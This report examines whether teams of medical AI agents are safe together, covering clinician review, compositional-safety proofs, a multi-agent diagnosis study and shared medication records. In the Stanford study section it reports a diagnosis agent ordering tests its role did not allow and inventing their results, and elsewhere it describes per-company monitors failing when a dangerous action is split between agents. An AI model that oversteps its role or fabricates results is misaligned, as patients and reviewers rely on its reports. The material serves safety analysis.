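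Approving an AI-drafted message is similar to approving a refill that an agent proposes. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

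Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can recognise a wrong word on the page. Omissions, such as a supplement the notes don't mention, are harder to find because the doctor has to think of what should have been there.

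Presenting the advice better may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the interval is wide enough that the benefit could be very small. The rating would also fail if all three models lacked the same knowledge, and a green light might then make doctors less careful.

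All these experiments showed people a mistake and measured whether they noticed it. But in a strictly emergent failure, the advice on the screen is acceptable. A doctor with no automation bias who saw only the vitamin and the nasal spray on the list would probably approve the sertraline recommendation.

### Pharmacists and nurses who check last

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues asked 30 US pharmacists to compare photographs of filled bottles with a reference image. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI advice. Half saw only whether the pill's features matched, and the others also saw how certain the model was.

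Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of wrongly filled bottles. When the AI correctly recommended rejection, this rose to 91.8% with the simple display and 96.1% with the display of certainty. When the AI wrongly approved the bottle, they rejected 76.7% (23 of 30) with the simple display and 83.3% (25 of 30) with the display of certainty. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, and a difference of two decisions is too small to show whether displaying certainty helps when the AI is wrong.

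The researchers had also lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98% to 79% so that errors would occur often enough to study. A pharmacist whose system is wrong once in 65 bottles has much less reason to stay alert. Matching pills to a picture also cannot reveal an interaction; it would only confirm, correctly, that the man's bottle contains sertraline.

One way to protect a checker's judgement is to hide the AI's advice until they have decided, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which doctors were more accurate when advice came second, and another in which veterinary radiologists were less accurate because they rarely changed their minds. In the paper's own experiment with 50 pharmacists, trust fell most when the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision. A system that warns people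 after they decide therefore has to be right most of the time, or they will come to ignore it, as many already do with prescribing alerts.

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines, but *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of required second checks nurses carried out ranged from about half to nearly all. Only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already had the first nurse's answer, and these "primed" checks had no significant benefit. Nurses were short of time, and some juniors hesitated to question a senior colleague.

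*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". One nurse explained why it is skipped: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is sensible if only the dose can be wrong. But when several agents advise the same patient, Wednesday's dose can become dangerous by Saturday because of what another agent recommended on Friday.

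### When each checker relies on the others

Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist each miss 10% of dangerous prescriptions. The share that gets past both is the doctor's miss rate multiplied by the chance that the pharmacist misses the same prescription:

- If their misses are independent, that chance is 10%, and 1% get through (0.10 × 0.10).
- If the pharmacist misses half of what the doctor missed, 5% get through (0.10 × 0.50).
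- If they fail on exactly the same prescriptions, 10% get through (0.10 × 1), and the second check adds nothing.

Missing information moves the result towards the last case. If St John's wort isn't in the record, everyone who relies on the record will miss it, however many people sign off. A checker who asked the patient to show everything he takes at home might find it.

The calculation also assumes that people check as carefully when someone else is checking as they would alone. The doctor may approve a borderline prescription because the pharmacist will look at it, while the pharmacist lets it pass because the doctor must have had a reason. If this raises each person's miss rate from 10% to 32%, even two independent checks let through about 10% of errors (0.32 × 0.32), the same as one careful person. This can happen without anyone being lazy, because each is making a reasonable guess about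 what the other did.

In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 21 articles and warn that agreement among agents encourages clinicians to defer, until oversight becomes a formality. The warning rests mostly on theory and on studies of single systems. It fits the evidence on false consensus, but to measure how much agreement adds to deference, an experiment would have to show doctors the same wrong advice from one agent and from a unanimous team.

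### An experiment on intervening in a team of agents

If a person does step in, the agents may not make good use of the intervention. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated consultations, correct interventions improved diagnostic accuracy by up to 40%, and incorrect or biased ones reduced it by up to 6%. Both figures and the word "human" need explanation.

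Five agents, all running on GPT-4.1, played a patient, a doctor, a specialist, a source of test results and the intervener, so no people intervened. The doctor agent questioned the patient for ten turns and could then consult the specialist for five more, naming its best diagnosis after each turn. The researchers looked for "fault points", turns at which this diagnosis changed unusually sharply. At these points, the intervening agent, which had been given the correct diagnosis, suggested a right or wrong area of medicine to consider, with or without reasons.

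The results depend heavily on which cases the researchers compared:

| Cases | No intervention | Best result after a correct suggestion | Worst result after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| 50 cases, suggestions imitating human biases | 50% | not tested | 44% |
| 25 cases with fault points in both phases | 60% | 76% | 32% |
| 25 cases with three fault points | 19% | 60% | 32% |
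| 1,061 cases, intervention at a fixed moment | 25.4% | 30.2% | 26.9% |

The 6% is a fall of six percentage points, from 50% to 44%, when the suggestion imitated an overconfident doctor. Wrong suggestions caused a larger fall of 28 points in the third row. The paper does not explain the 40%, but it most likely comes from the rise from 19% to 60%. The 19% baseline is doubtful because scores on 25 cases should be multiples of 4%. It matches 4 out of 21, and another comparison in the paper used 21 cases, so the largest gain may compare two different sets of patients. The main comparison supports a smaller gain of ten points.

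Whether intervening is worthwhile depends on how often the person is right. In the main comparison, a correct suggestion with reasons raised accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 2, so someone who was right more than 17% of the time would help on average. In the 25 cases with interventions in both phases, a correct suggestion without reasons raised accuracy by 16 points and a wrong one lowered it by 20, so the person would have to be right more than 56% of the time. These sets are too small to show which threshold is more accurate. In the largest set, even wrong suggestions slightly raised accuracy, perhaps because any interruption made the doctor agent reconsider.

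When the suggestions were correct, the doctor agent also tended to settle on a diagnosis earlier and sometimes skipped the specialist. A doctor who helps a team of agents with one problem could therefore make them less likely to find a second.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Companies and regulators often respond to worries about medical AI by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who approves the output or can override it. Many clinicians agree this is necessary. Bitterman, a researcher quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, calls it an essential step but not a single solution, because people who rely more on the models may miss errors. The safeguard works only if the person has enough time, can see all the advice, and has the authority to stop it.

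Clinicians already have little time for checking. Lester and colleagues cite figures that an average US community pharmacy handles about 1,215 prescriptions a week and that pharmacists spend 30–48% of their time on verification. If one pharmacist is on duty for 60 hours a week, that leaves 53 to 85 seconds per prescription. AI can save time elsewhere, but checking its work also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, reports that doctors may spend longer correcting AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. A hospital that introduces agents to save labour will be tempted to cut the time that clinicians need for useful review.

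The condition most often missing is that the reviewer can see all the advice. If a different doctor checked each of the man's three agents, each doctor would have only the same partial list as the agent. All three could do the job well and he would still end up on apixaban, St John's wort, sertraline and ibuprofen. One doctor with the full list of ten products would be more useful than all three. AI can help by finding information in a patient's file, but only if somebody has put it there. Scientific American reports that a Stanford tool for questioning patients' records found critical information buried in the file of a person with cancer.

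A person's authority depends on when they act as well as on their rank. A pharmacist can refuse to dispense a drug, and a nurse can refuse to give it. A physician who reviews prescriptions a week later, as Nolla plans for some of its Utah patients, can correct a pattern but is too late to prevent the first dose. None of them can cancel another company's recommendation, even if the law would hold them liable for their own. The man can buy the ibuprofen at a supermarket without anyone's approval, so he is the last person who can stop that combination.

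## Why testing each agent alone does not show that the combination is safe

Testers who examine only one agent can miss a dangerous combination, just as a reviewer who sees only one agent's advice can. Suppose all three agents that advise the man with the pillbox had passed an isolated evaluation, in which testers gave each agent its own task with the others absent. Their combined advice would be just as dangerous as before, so the passes would not show that the agents are safe for him.

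Testing each agent alone is still worthwhile because it can catch wrong doses, invented facts and failures to ask about other medicines. An agent that makes these mistakes alone will probably also make them when working with others. But even if every agent passes, the combination may be unsafe, except under conditions that are hard to meet.

### A proof with three elements

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two safe systems can be unsafe together. The proof describes a system as a set of capabilities (things it can do) and a set of rules. Each rule has one or more conditions and a result, which it adds to the capabilities only when all the conditions are present.

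A system's closure is the set of all capabilities it can reach. It includes the capabilities the system starts with and any that are added by applying every rule whose conditions are met, repeatedly, until nothing new appears. The system is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. In the paper's example of a travel-booking system, two starting capabilities (understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile) lead to a closure of 12, including issuing tickets and selling insurance.

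The proof needs only three elements, a, b and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule: a and b together produce f.

- The set {a} is safe. The rule cannot fire without b, so the closure is {a}.
- The set {b} is safe for the same reason.
- The combined set {a, b} is unsafe. The rule fires, and the closure is {a, b, f}.

In a medical illustration, a means that the patient takes an anticoagulant, b that the patient takes an NSAID, and f that the risk of bleeding is unacceptably high. One agent adds the anticoagulant and another adds the NSAID. Testers could run either agent alone on a million patients without seeing f, unless some of those patients already took the other drug. Spera's examples involve software tools, and this medical version is simplified, because some patients need both drugs and their doctors accept the risk.

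Testing each agent alone would be enough if every rule had only one condition, because combining two sets could then never produce anything that one of them did not already produce alone. For example, testing the agent that wrote a prescription can reveal an overdose in that single prescription.

Agents can also cause harm by stopping a medicine or supplement, although Spera's model assumes that removing a capability from a safe set always leaves a safe set. When a patient needs both an anticoagulant and an NSAID, doctors often add a drug that reduces stomach acid to protect the stomach. An agent that stops this drug makes the remaining combination more dangerous. Stopping St John's wort can also raise the level of apixaban in a patient's blood.

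Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians described the same effect in rule-based programs in the 1970s, and security researchers have long studied how harmless permissions can combine into a dangerous one. Spera applies the mathematics to AI agents and adds methods for checking them. The paper mentions a provisional patent for these methods, and this commercial interest is a reason to want outside tests of them. It does not affect the proof, which a reader can check in a minute.

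The theorem does not establish how often such cases occur. Spera examined 900 task sequences from two public benchmarks of tool-using AI and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended on several others at once. Such a dependency need not be harmful. For example, comparing the prices of complete trips requires both a flight search and a hotel search. For medicines, the prescribing data are a better guide, and they suggested that about one new pair in twenty interacts, often mildly.

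Another of Spera's theorems is more useful for prevention. It states that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, which is a dangerous set that becomes safe if any one element is removed. For the man with the pillbox, such sets would include apixaban with ibuprofen, and ibuprofen with ramipril and indapamide. Finding all the minimal unsafe sets can take a lot of computation, but once these are listed, a program can quickly check any group of agents. An ordinary interaction checker works in much the same way, but it can help the man only if somebody enters all ten of his products.

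### Why approving agents one at a time is not enough

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no list of approved agents can separate all the safe pairs from the unsafe ones, however thoroughly a regulator tests each agent. In the proof, one agent sends a number, and the other does something dangerous only if that number matches the one it is set to respond to. Every agent is harmless alone, but some pairs are dangerous.

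Four invented medical agents can show the same pattern:

| | Pain agent that recommends ibuprofen | Pain agent that recommends full-dose paracetamol |
|---|---|---|
| Heart agent that renews apixaban | Dangerous (bleeding) | Acceptable |
| Cold-and-flu agent that recommends a remedy containing paracetamol | Acceptable | Dangerous (overdose) |

To allow both acceptable pairs, the regulator has to put all four agents on the list, but that also allows both dangerous pairs. Excluding both pain agents would prevent the harm but also forbid two useful combinations. A list of individual agents can therefore be safe only if it is too strict. To do better, the regulator would have to approve combinations or attach conditions to how each agent may be used.

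Franco and Gershenson also show that one can in principle check a whole group as if it were one large agent, provided that the agents' memory and running time are limited. This is difficult because the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent. If each agent could be in 1,000 states, three agents together could be in a billion, and real agents have far more than 1,000. This result concerns certainty about every possible case, so it does not rule out a test that shows failures are rare.

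Their argument about monitors applies directly to separate companies. Suppose each company runs a program that blocks dangerous actions by its own agent. If a dangerous action is divided between two agents, each monitor checks only one half, which is harmless alone, and allows it, even if it would have blocked the whole action. A more intelligent monitor would do no better without access to what the other agent was doing, and companies have little reason to share their patients' data with one another.

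### The best agent for each task

The proofs show that components that work well alone can fail in combination, and an experiment at Stanford found an example in real patients' records. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) used 2,400 cases of acute abdominal pain from one American hospital. Every patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel).

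The researchers divided diagnosis into three tasks. An agent first gathered information by requesting examinations, laboratory tests and scans. A separate program supplied only the results the agent requested. The agent then interpreted the laboratory results by marking each value as high, normal or low, and finally ranked the possible diagnoses.

They set aside 20 cases for writing prompts and used half of the rest to choose the agents. Eight models each did all three tasks alone, and the researchers picked the best model for each task:

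- GPT-4o for gathering information, because it covered the most guideline recommendations per test ordered.
- GPT-4.1 for interpretation, because it classified 85.4% of laboratory values correctly.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis, because its first choice was right in 78.0% of cases.

On the remaining 1,190 cases, the team assembled from these three models made the right diagnosis 67.7% of the time. The most accurate team reached 77.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash working alone reached 75.6%. Because the 77.4% team was picked by its results on these same cases, luck may have slightly widened the gap between the two teams. But the assembled team was more accurate than only two of the other 25 teams, even though it beat most of them on the researchers' measures of gathering and interpretation.

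The most accurate team used two of the same models in different roles. Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered and interpreted the information, and GPT-4o made the diagnosis.

According to Bedi and colleagues, the failures began when GPT-4o stopped gathering information too early. In 7.1% of cases it left out essential information, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried to order tests itself, which its role did not allow, and made up the results. This happened in 165 cases (13.9%), compared with five (0.4%) for the most accurate team. The assembled team got 174 cases wrong that the most accurate team got right. Invented results accounted for 81 of these and insufficient information for 63.

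The researchers blame poor compatibility. In their view, models from different companies present information differently, and the diagnosis agent could not adapt to an unfamiliar partner. Their published scores suggest that thin information was at least as important:

| Gathering | Interpretation | Diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.2% |
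| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 77.4% |

Replacing only the gathering agent raised accuracy by more than five points, even though the new teams still mixed models from three companies. The team that used only GPT-4o reached just 71.0% accuracy, despite having no mix of models. GPT-4o's teams covered about 46% of the recommended examination and test categories, compared with 71% for the most accurate team.

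But the choice of diagnosis agent also mattered. With the same sparse information, Llama 3.3 70B scored four points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been the best diagnostician when it gathered its own information. The selection round had not tested how Gemini would perform when another agent gave it too little information.

One fair criticism is that the researchers chose a bad measure. Coverage per test rewards an agent for ordering few tests, and across all the systems it had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis (−0.06). A better measure might have produced a better team. However, the researchers had tried to prevent this problem by requiring coverage above 50%. GPT-4o met that requirement when it did all three tasks, but its coverage fell below 50% when it only gathered information. The researchers could discover this drop only by running the team.

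This was an emergent failure in the wide sense, because an agent that invents a test result has itself made an error. The models are now old, and newer ones may invent fewer results. The study also covered only one hospital and four conditions. Still, the finding is good evidence against buying the best product for each task and assuming that the products will work well together.

### What a contract between agents would require

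Testing components separately is easier to justify when engineers also check that the components fit together. Engineers who build large systems often write a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They test each component against its contract, then check that the components meet one another's assumptions. Spera discusses this approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, as one of the closest to the paper's own method.

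A contract for an agent that recommends medicines could assume that the agent receives a complete and current list of everything the patient takes. It would guarantee that the agent adds a product only if the new list contains no dangerous combination, and that the agent records the addition.

If every agent kept this contract, isolated tests would be enough. Suppose the list starts out safe and complete. Each agent checks a product against the whole list before adding and recording it, so the next agent also receives a safe and complete list, however many agents contribute. A tester could check each agent alone by giving it lists that include other agents' drugs. This is consistent with Spera's proof, because in that proof each set was safe by itself and nobody was required to check the combination.

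The argument is sound, but it relies on several easily overlooked assumptions, one of which is that the list is complete. The wellness app's agent could check ibuprofen correctly against its own short list and still miss the man's apixaban. No test of the agent can show whether the list includes apixaban, because that depends on the man, his clinic and the connection between their records.

The contract also assumes that agents act one at a time. Suppose two agents read the same safe list, and then one adds apixaban while the other adds ibuprofen. Each agent checked its drug against the list, but the list did not yet contain the other drug. To prevent this, each agent would have to repeat the check when it records its addition, while the system stops anyone else from changing the list.

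Everyone who can add a product, including doctors, shops and the patient, has to follow the contract. The list may also become unsafe without an addition, such as when somebody stops the St John's wort or the man's kidneys get worse. The contract would therefore have to require a new check after any change in his treatment or health.

The agents also need a common standard for what is dangerous. One agent might accept a small increase in bleeding risk from sertraline, and another might accept a further increase from ibuprofen. If each considers only the increase it causes, the total risk can exceed what either agent would have accepted.

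Finally, the argument depends on the guarantee always holding, but a language model's guarantees hold only most of the time. Suppose each addition has a 1% chance of creating a dangerous combination that the agent misses. After ten additions, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, if the misses are independent. A 99% success rate in isolated tests would then be much weaker evidence of the patient's safety than it seems.

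Engineers usually use contracts to verify a fixed set of components, so contracts suit a hospital that controls its agents better than they suit a patient who can sign up for another service at any time. Even in a hospital, somebody has to test whether the contracts' assumptions hold when all the agents and people work together.

### How to test the joint plan

That calls for a system-level evaluation, which tests the combined effect of everyone who acts on one patient. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for Australia's Gradient Institute, gives general guidance on such tests. Its premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

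Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simulations and increasing exposure to real harm in stages. Testers should also compare the system with suitable baselines, study data from its use, and search for hidden weaknesses. Because nobody understands language models well enough to rely on one method, Reid and colleagues want several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. They cover only agents under one organisation's control and do not prescribe a fixed procedure, but their advice can be turned into a test for medicines.

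The testers first plant conflicts that span agents. In one case, the heart agent's record might include apixaban, while the patient tells the pain agent only about a sore back. Pharmacists confirm that each agent's likely recommendation would be acceptable given the facts it has, and that the combination would be dangerous. Other cases involve three products, the same ingredient under two names, a drug that somebody stops, or a supplement the patient forgets to mention. Each case has a matching version without the conflict, so the testers can count false alarms. Hidden-profile tests such as HiddenBench also divide the facts among agents, but their agents can talk to one another.

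The testers then have clinicians score the joint plan, which lists everything the patient would take after following all the advice. The clinicians aren't told which arrangement of agents produced it. They should count missing treatments as well as dangerous combinations, because otherwise an agent that recommended nothing would appear safe.

Next, one agent receives all the facts and plans the whole treatment. If it also recommends ibuprofen with apixaban, the model probably lacks the knowledge or judgement to avoid the conflict, and sharing more information will not be enough. If it avoids the combination, the failure more likely came from dividing the information or the work. The single agent should get as many attempts as the separate agents have in total, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of trying more often.

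Removing agents one at a time helps to locate the cause of a failure. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, classifies failures by what happens when the connection between agents is removed. If the failure stays the same, it is inherited from one of the agents. If it becomes less likely or less serious, the interaction had amplified it. If it disappears, the combination had created it. These categories roughly match a plain error, an emergent failure in the wide sense and an emergent failure in the strict sense, although testers must still check whether each agent's action was acceptable.

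For the man with the pillbox, removal would give these results:

| What the testers remove | Risky pairs left | Three-drug risk to the kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | Present |
| The heart clinic's four drugs | 2 | Absent |
| The wellness app's St John's wort and ibuprofen | 1 | Absent |
| The mental-health service's sertraline | 4 | Present |

None of the seven pairs comes from a single agent's recommendations, so all of them result from the combination. The table does not show who should make a change. Removing the heart drugs would eliminate five of the pairs, but the man needs those drugs, and the sensible change is to stop the ibuprofen.

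Removing one agent at a time can also mislead testers. If another service had recommended naproxen, which is also an NSAID, removing either the ibuprofen or the naproxen recommendation would still leave an NSAID in the patient's plan, so neither would seem to matter. Testers therefore need to remove some agents in pairs. In a designed team, they also have to repeat each run, because the remaining agents may behave differently when one is missing and a model's answers vary between runs anyway.

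The last step is to inspect the process, as MedAgentAudit does for discussions. A pain agent might avoid ibuprofen only because it has hallucinated that the patient has an ulcer. The plan would be safe this time, but if a change in wording removed that error, the agent could recommend ibuprofen. Privacy tests also support looking beyond the final answer. In their survey of safety benchmarks for agents, Li and colleagues describe AgentLeak, which tracks private information through teams of agents. Audits of final outputs alone missed 41.7% of the violations it found.

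### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a system handles 300 planted conflicts and produces no dangerous joint plan. The true failure rate may still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, let p be the chance of failure in each case. The chance of no failures in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

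(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result therefore supports a failure rate of no more than about 1%. That is still consistent with up to about 100 dangerous plans among 10,000 patients with conflicts like those in the test. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

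The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If the testers wrote 30 conflicts and made ten versions of each by changing names and ages, they might have little more evidence than 30 cases provide. The upper bound would then be as high as 9.5%. It is also 9.5% for any kind of conflict that appears in only 30 of the 300 cases, such as combinations of three drugs.

A test case with a planted conflict is also more dangerous than an ordinary visit, so the 1% failure rate overstates the share of all patients at risk. If 5% of users had a conflict that spanned their agents, a 1% failure rate in those cases would affect about one user in 2,000. But this estimate holds only if the test resembles real use. An invented patient who reliably reports every medicine would make the agents look safer than they are for the man with the pillbox.

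A clean result also applies only to the agents and versions that the testers used. With 20 services to choose from, there are 1,140 possible groups of three. Testing each group on 300 cases would take 342,000 runs, and the testers would have to repeat many of them whenever a company changed its model. For separate agents, it is more realistic to test the most common combinations thoroughly and sample the rest.

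### What existing benchmarks cover

Few existing benchmarks come close to this kind of test. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety published between 2023 and early 2026, nine of which deal mainly with risks from several agents. This is more than for any other risk in the survey, but the count overstates the coverage because all nine run in isolated test environments and give agents a limited set of tools. Six measure only safety, so a team of agents could score well on them without doing anything useful.

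Most of the nine concern attacks, secret cooperation or leaks of private information. Some involve medicine, such as attacks on healthcare agents or the allocation of hospital resources. As the survey describes them, none tests whether well-behaved agents can make recommendations that are each acceptable but together harm a patient. Li and colleagues also found no benchmark that tests how failures spread between agents in real deployments.

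SafeAgents, one of the nine, directly compared agents alone and in teams using existing attack tests. On one test, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against single agents and 83.7% of the time against teams with a central orchestrator. The attacks were deliberate and the agents ran computer code, so these figures do not carry over to medicine, but they show that an agent's safety score can change considerably when it joins a team.

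Even the results for single agents depend on the choice of test. Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them consistently (a concordance of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks test different risks, so a hospital learns very little from a company's report that its agent "passed a safety evaluation" unless the report also names the risk tested.

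A hospital that controls all its agents could test the whole system now, using invented patients and its own pharmacists. Separate services are harder to test together because no company has access to all of them. Outside researchers could present the same invented patient to several consumer apps and combine the advice, but they could not easily include a service that checks for a real prescription before answering.

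## A shared record of medicines, supplements and warnings

A contract between agents works only if each agent receives a complete and current list of what the patient takes. A shared safety record would supply that list by keeping the patient's medicines, supplements, allergies and warnings in one place. Every agent would have to read it before acting and update it afterwards. For the man with the pillbox, it would replace three separate lists, under which no agent sees both products in 73% of the pairs he takes.

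### What the record would contain

A product's name is not enough. An entry for the man's St John's wort shows what else another agent or a pharmacist would need:

| Field | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product | St John's wort tablets, with the brand | Brands differ in how much hyperforin they contain |
| Dose and start date | One tablet a day since 12 March | The effect on apixaban builds up over about two weeks |
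| Who added it | The wellness app's agent | A pharmacist knows whom to contact |
| Source | The man confirmed that he takes it | A recommendation alone doesn't show that he bought it |
| Reason | Low mood | The mental-health agent can see that he is already treating it |
| Status | Proposed, current or stopped, with a date | His apixaban level will rise for weeks after he stops the herb |
| Open warning | May lower apixaban; clinic pharmacist to decide | Nobody assumes that someone else has settled it |

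Allergies need their own entries, which should describe the reaction as well as the substance, because a mild rash after penicillin is a very different warning from a collapse.

Agents would also have to follow some rules:

1. Read the current list before recommending anything.
2. Check the new product against the whole list, including combinations of three and the total dose of each ingredient.
3. Save the product as "proposed" before telling the patient about it.
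4. Hand any unresolved conflict to a named person, and keep the warning open until that person decides.

The order in the third rule matters because the man could take his first ibuprofen tablet within minutes of reading the app's advice, and a check that runs after he takes it is too late.

The named person will sometimes accept a risk, for example by letting a patient take sertraline with apixaban. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose software that would let a clinician overrule a milder warning by giving a name and a reason, but would block an agent that tried to break a firm rule. The software would record each decision in a log that nobody could secretly change. They have not built the system.

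### Two agents at 10:01

Even a complete record depends on agents acting one at a time, as the contract assumes. Suppose a 66-year-old woman takes only levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Her doctors have just found that she has atrial fibrillation, and she has a sore knee.

| Time | Heart agent | Pain agent | Products on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the list | Reads the list | Levothyroxine |
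| Just after 10:00 | Checks apixaban against the list and finds no conflict | Checks ibuprofen against the list and finds no conflict | Levothyroxine |
| 10:01 | Adds apixaban | Adds ibuprofen | Levothyroxine, apixaban, ibuprofen |

Both checks were correct, but nobody checked apixaban against ibuprofen. Database engineers call this write skew. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes it as a rule violation that no single change, judged on its own view of the data, could have caused.

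The result is worse if each agent saves its own copy of the whole list, because the second copy erases the first agent's addition. The woman might then take both drugs while the record lists only ibuprofen. *S-Bus* (2026) reports that when four agents wrote to one shared entry, they silently overwrote one another in all 20 trials. It adds that LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, three popular toolkits for building teams of agents, have no rules about which agent may change shared data.

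Locking the list prevents both problems. The heart agent takes the lock at 10:00, before it reads anything, and the pain agent has to wait. When the pain agent opens the list at 10:02, it finds apixaban and suggests paracetamol instead. If the agents locked the list only while saving, they would still rely on what they had read at 10:00.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested locking with GPT-4o agents in three kinds of task, with 100 sessions each. Locking before reading eliminated every case of an agent acting on outdated information. Checking for conflicts only when an agent saved something left three failures in one of the tasks. In those sessions, an agent read an old version and passed on its decision without saving anything, so no check took place. A medical agent could do the same by telling a patient that a product is safe without recording it.

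The locking system silently dropped the work of any agent that found the data locked, which could leave the woman without an anticoagulant. A medical version would have to make the blocked agent try again, and release the lock if the agent holding it crashed.

The other remedy is to recheck at the moment of writing. Suppose both agents read version 7 of the list. The heart agent adds apixaban, which creates version 8. The pain agent then asks to add ibuprofen only if the list is still at version 7. The record rejects the request, and the agent has to read the list and check again. Web software has a standard way to make such a request, called If-Match. The record must compare the versions and save the change in one step.

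*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) addresses what software should recheck. A version check would refuse the ibuprofen even if the only change to the list had been a new eye drop. The record could instead rerun its interaction rules on the latest list and accept any addition that passes. This refuses fewer safe products but misses any danger the rules don't cover. A patient's list rarely changes twice in a minute, so the occasional unnecessary refusal would do little harm, and a version check seems the better default.

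Agents can also reuse information from earlier. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that in one test on software tasks, S-Bus could not observe 74% of what agents had read. If a pain agent relied on last week's copy of the list but its software attached today's version number, the check would still pass. Each proposal therefore has to include the version number of the copy the agent used.

### What exists in 2026

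Nobody appears to run a record that covers supplements and that AI agents from different companies must all read and update. But most of the parts for such a record already exist. Some countries have had shared medication lists for decades, and others have built them more recently.

The main standard for exchanging health data, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), has separate formats for what was prescribed, what a pharmacy supplied and what someone reportedly takes. Reports of what someone takes can include supplements the patient bought. Other formats cover allergies, possible interactions and where an entry came from.

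FHIR also supports version checks, but checking individual entries would not have helped the woman with the sore knee, because her two agents each created a new entry instead of changing an old one. For a version check to catch this, designers would have to make every addition change something the agents share, such as the list itself. FHIR also can't ensure that anyone fills in an entry or reads it.

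Agents have communication standards too. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to outside tools and data, so an agent could use it to open a medication list. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets agents from different developers exchange messages and tasks, so one agent could ask another about an entry on that list. Both are general-purpose, so developers still have to agree on what a medication record contains and when an agent must check it.

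National and provincial lists come closest to a full shared record. *Data resource profile* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PharmaNet, a database in British Columbia, Canada, to which pharmacists must report every outpatient prescription as they dispense it, whoever pays. It had over 1.8 billion records by December 2025, but it leaves out drugs used in hospitals, samples from doctors and drugs from some special programmes. In Denmark, hospital doctors and general practitioners (GPs) prescribe in the same system, the Shared Medication Record.

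Some countries also use software to check the list. *The Use of a Decision Support System in Swedish Pharmacies* describes a government-owned program that looks for interactions, duplicate treatments and excessive doses among a patient's stored prescriptions. It runs only when a pharmacist chooses to use it. *Reimbursed medication adherence enhancing interventions in 12 european countries* reports that GPs in Estonia can check a new prescription against all the medicines a patient currently uses, and that pharmacists can include products sold without a prescription. But checking a product at the counter doesn't necessarily record the purchase. An earlier Estonian survey, *Safety concerns in simultaneous use of prescription and 'over-the-counter’ medicines*, noted that GPs could not see what patients bought without a prescription.

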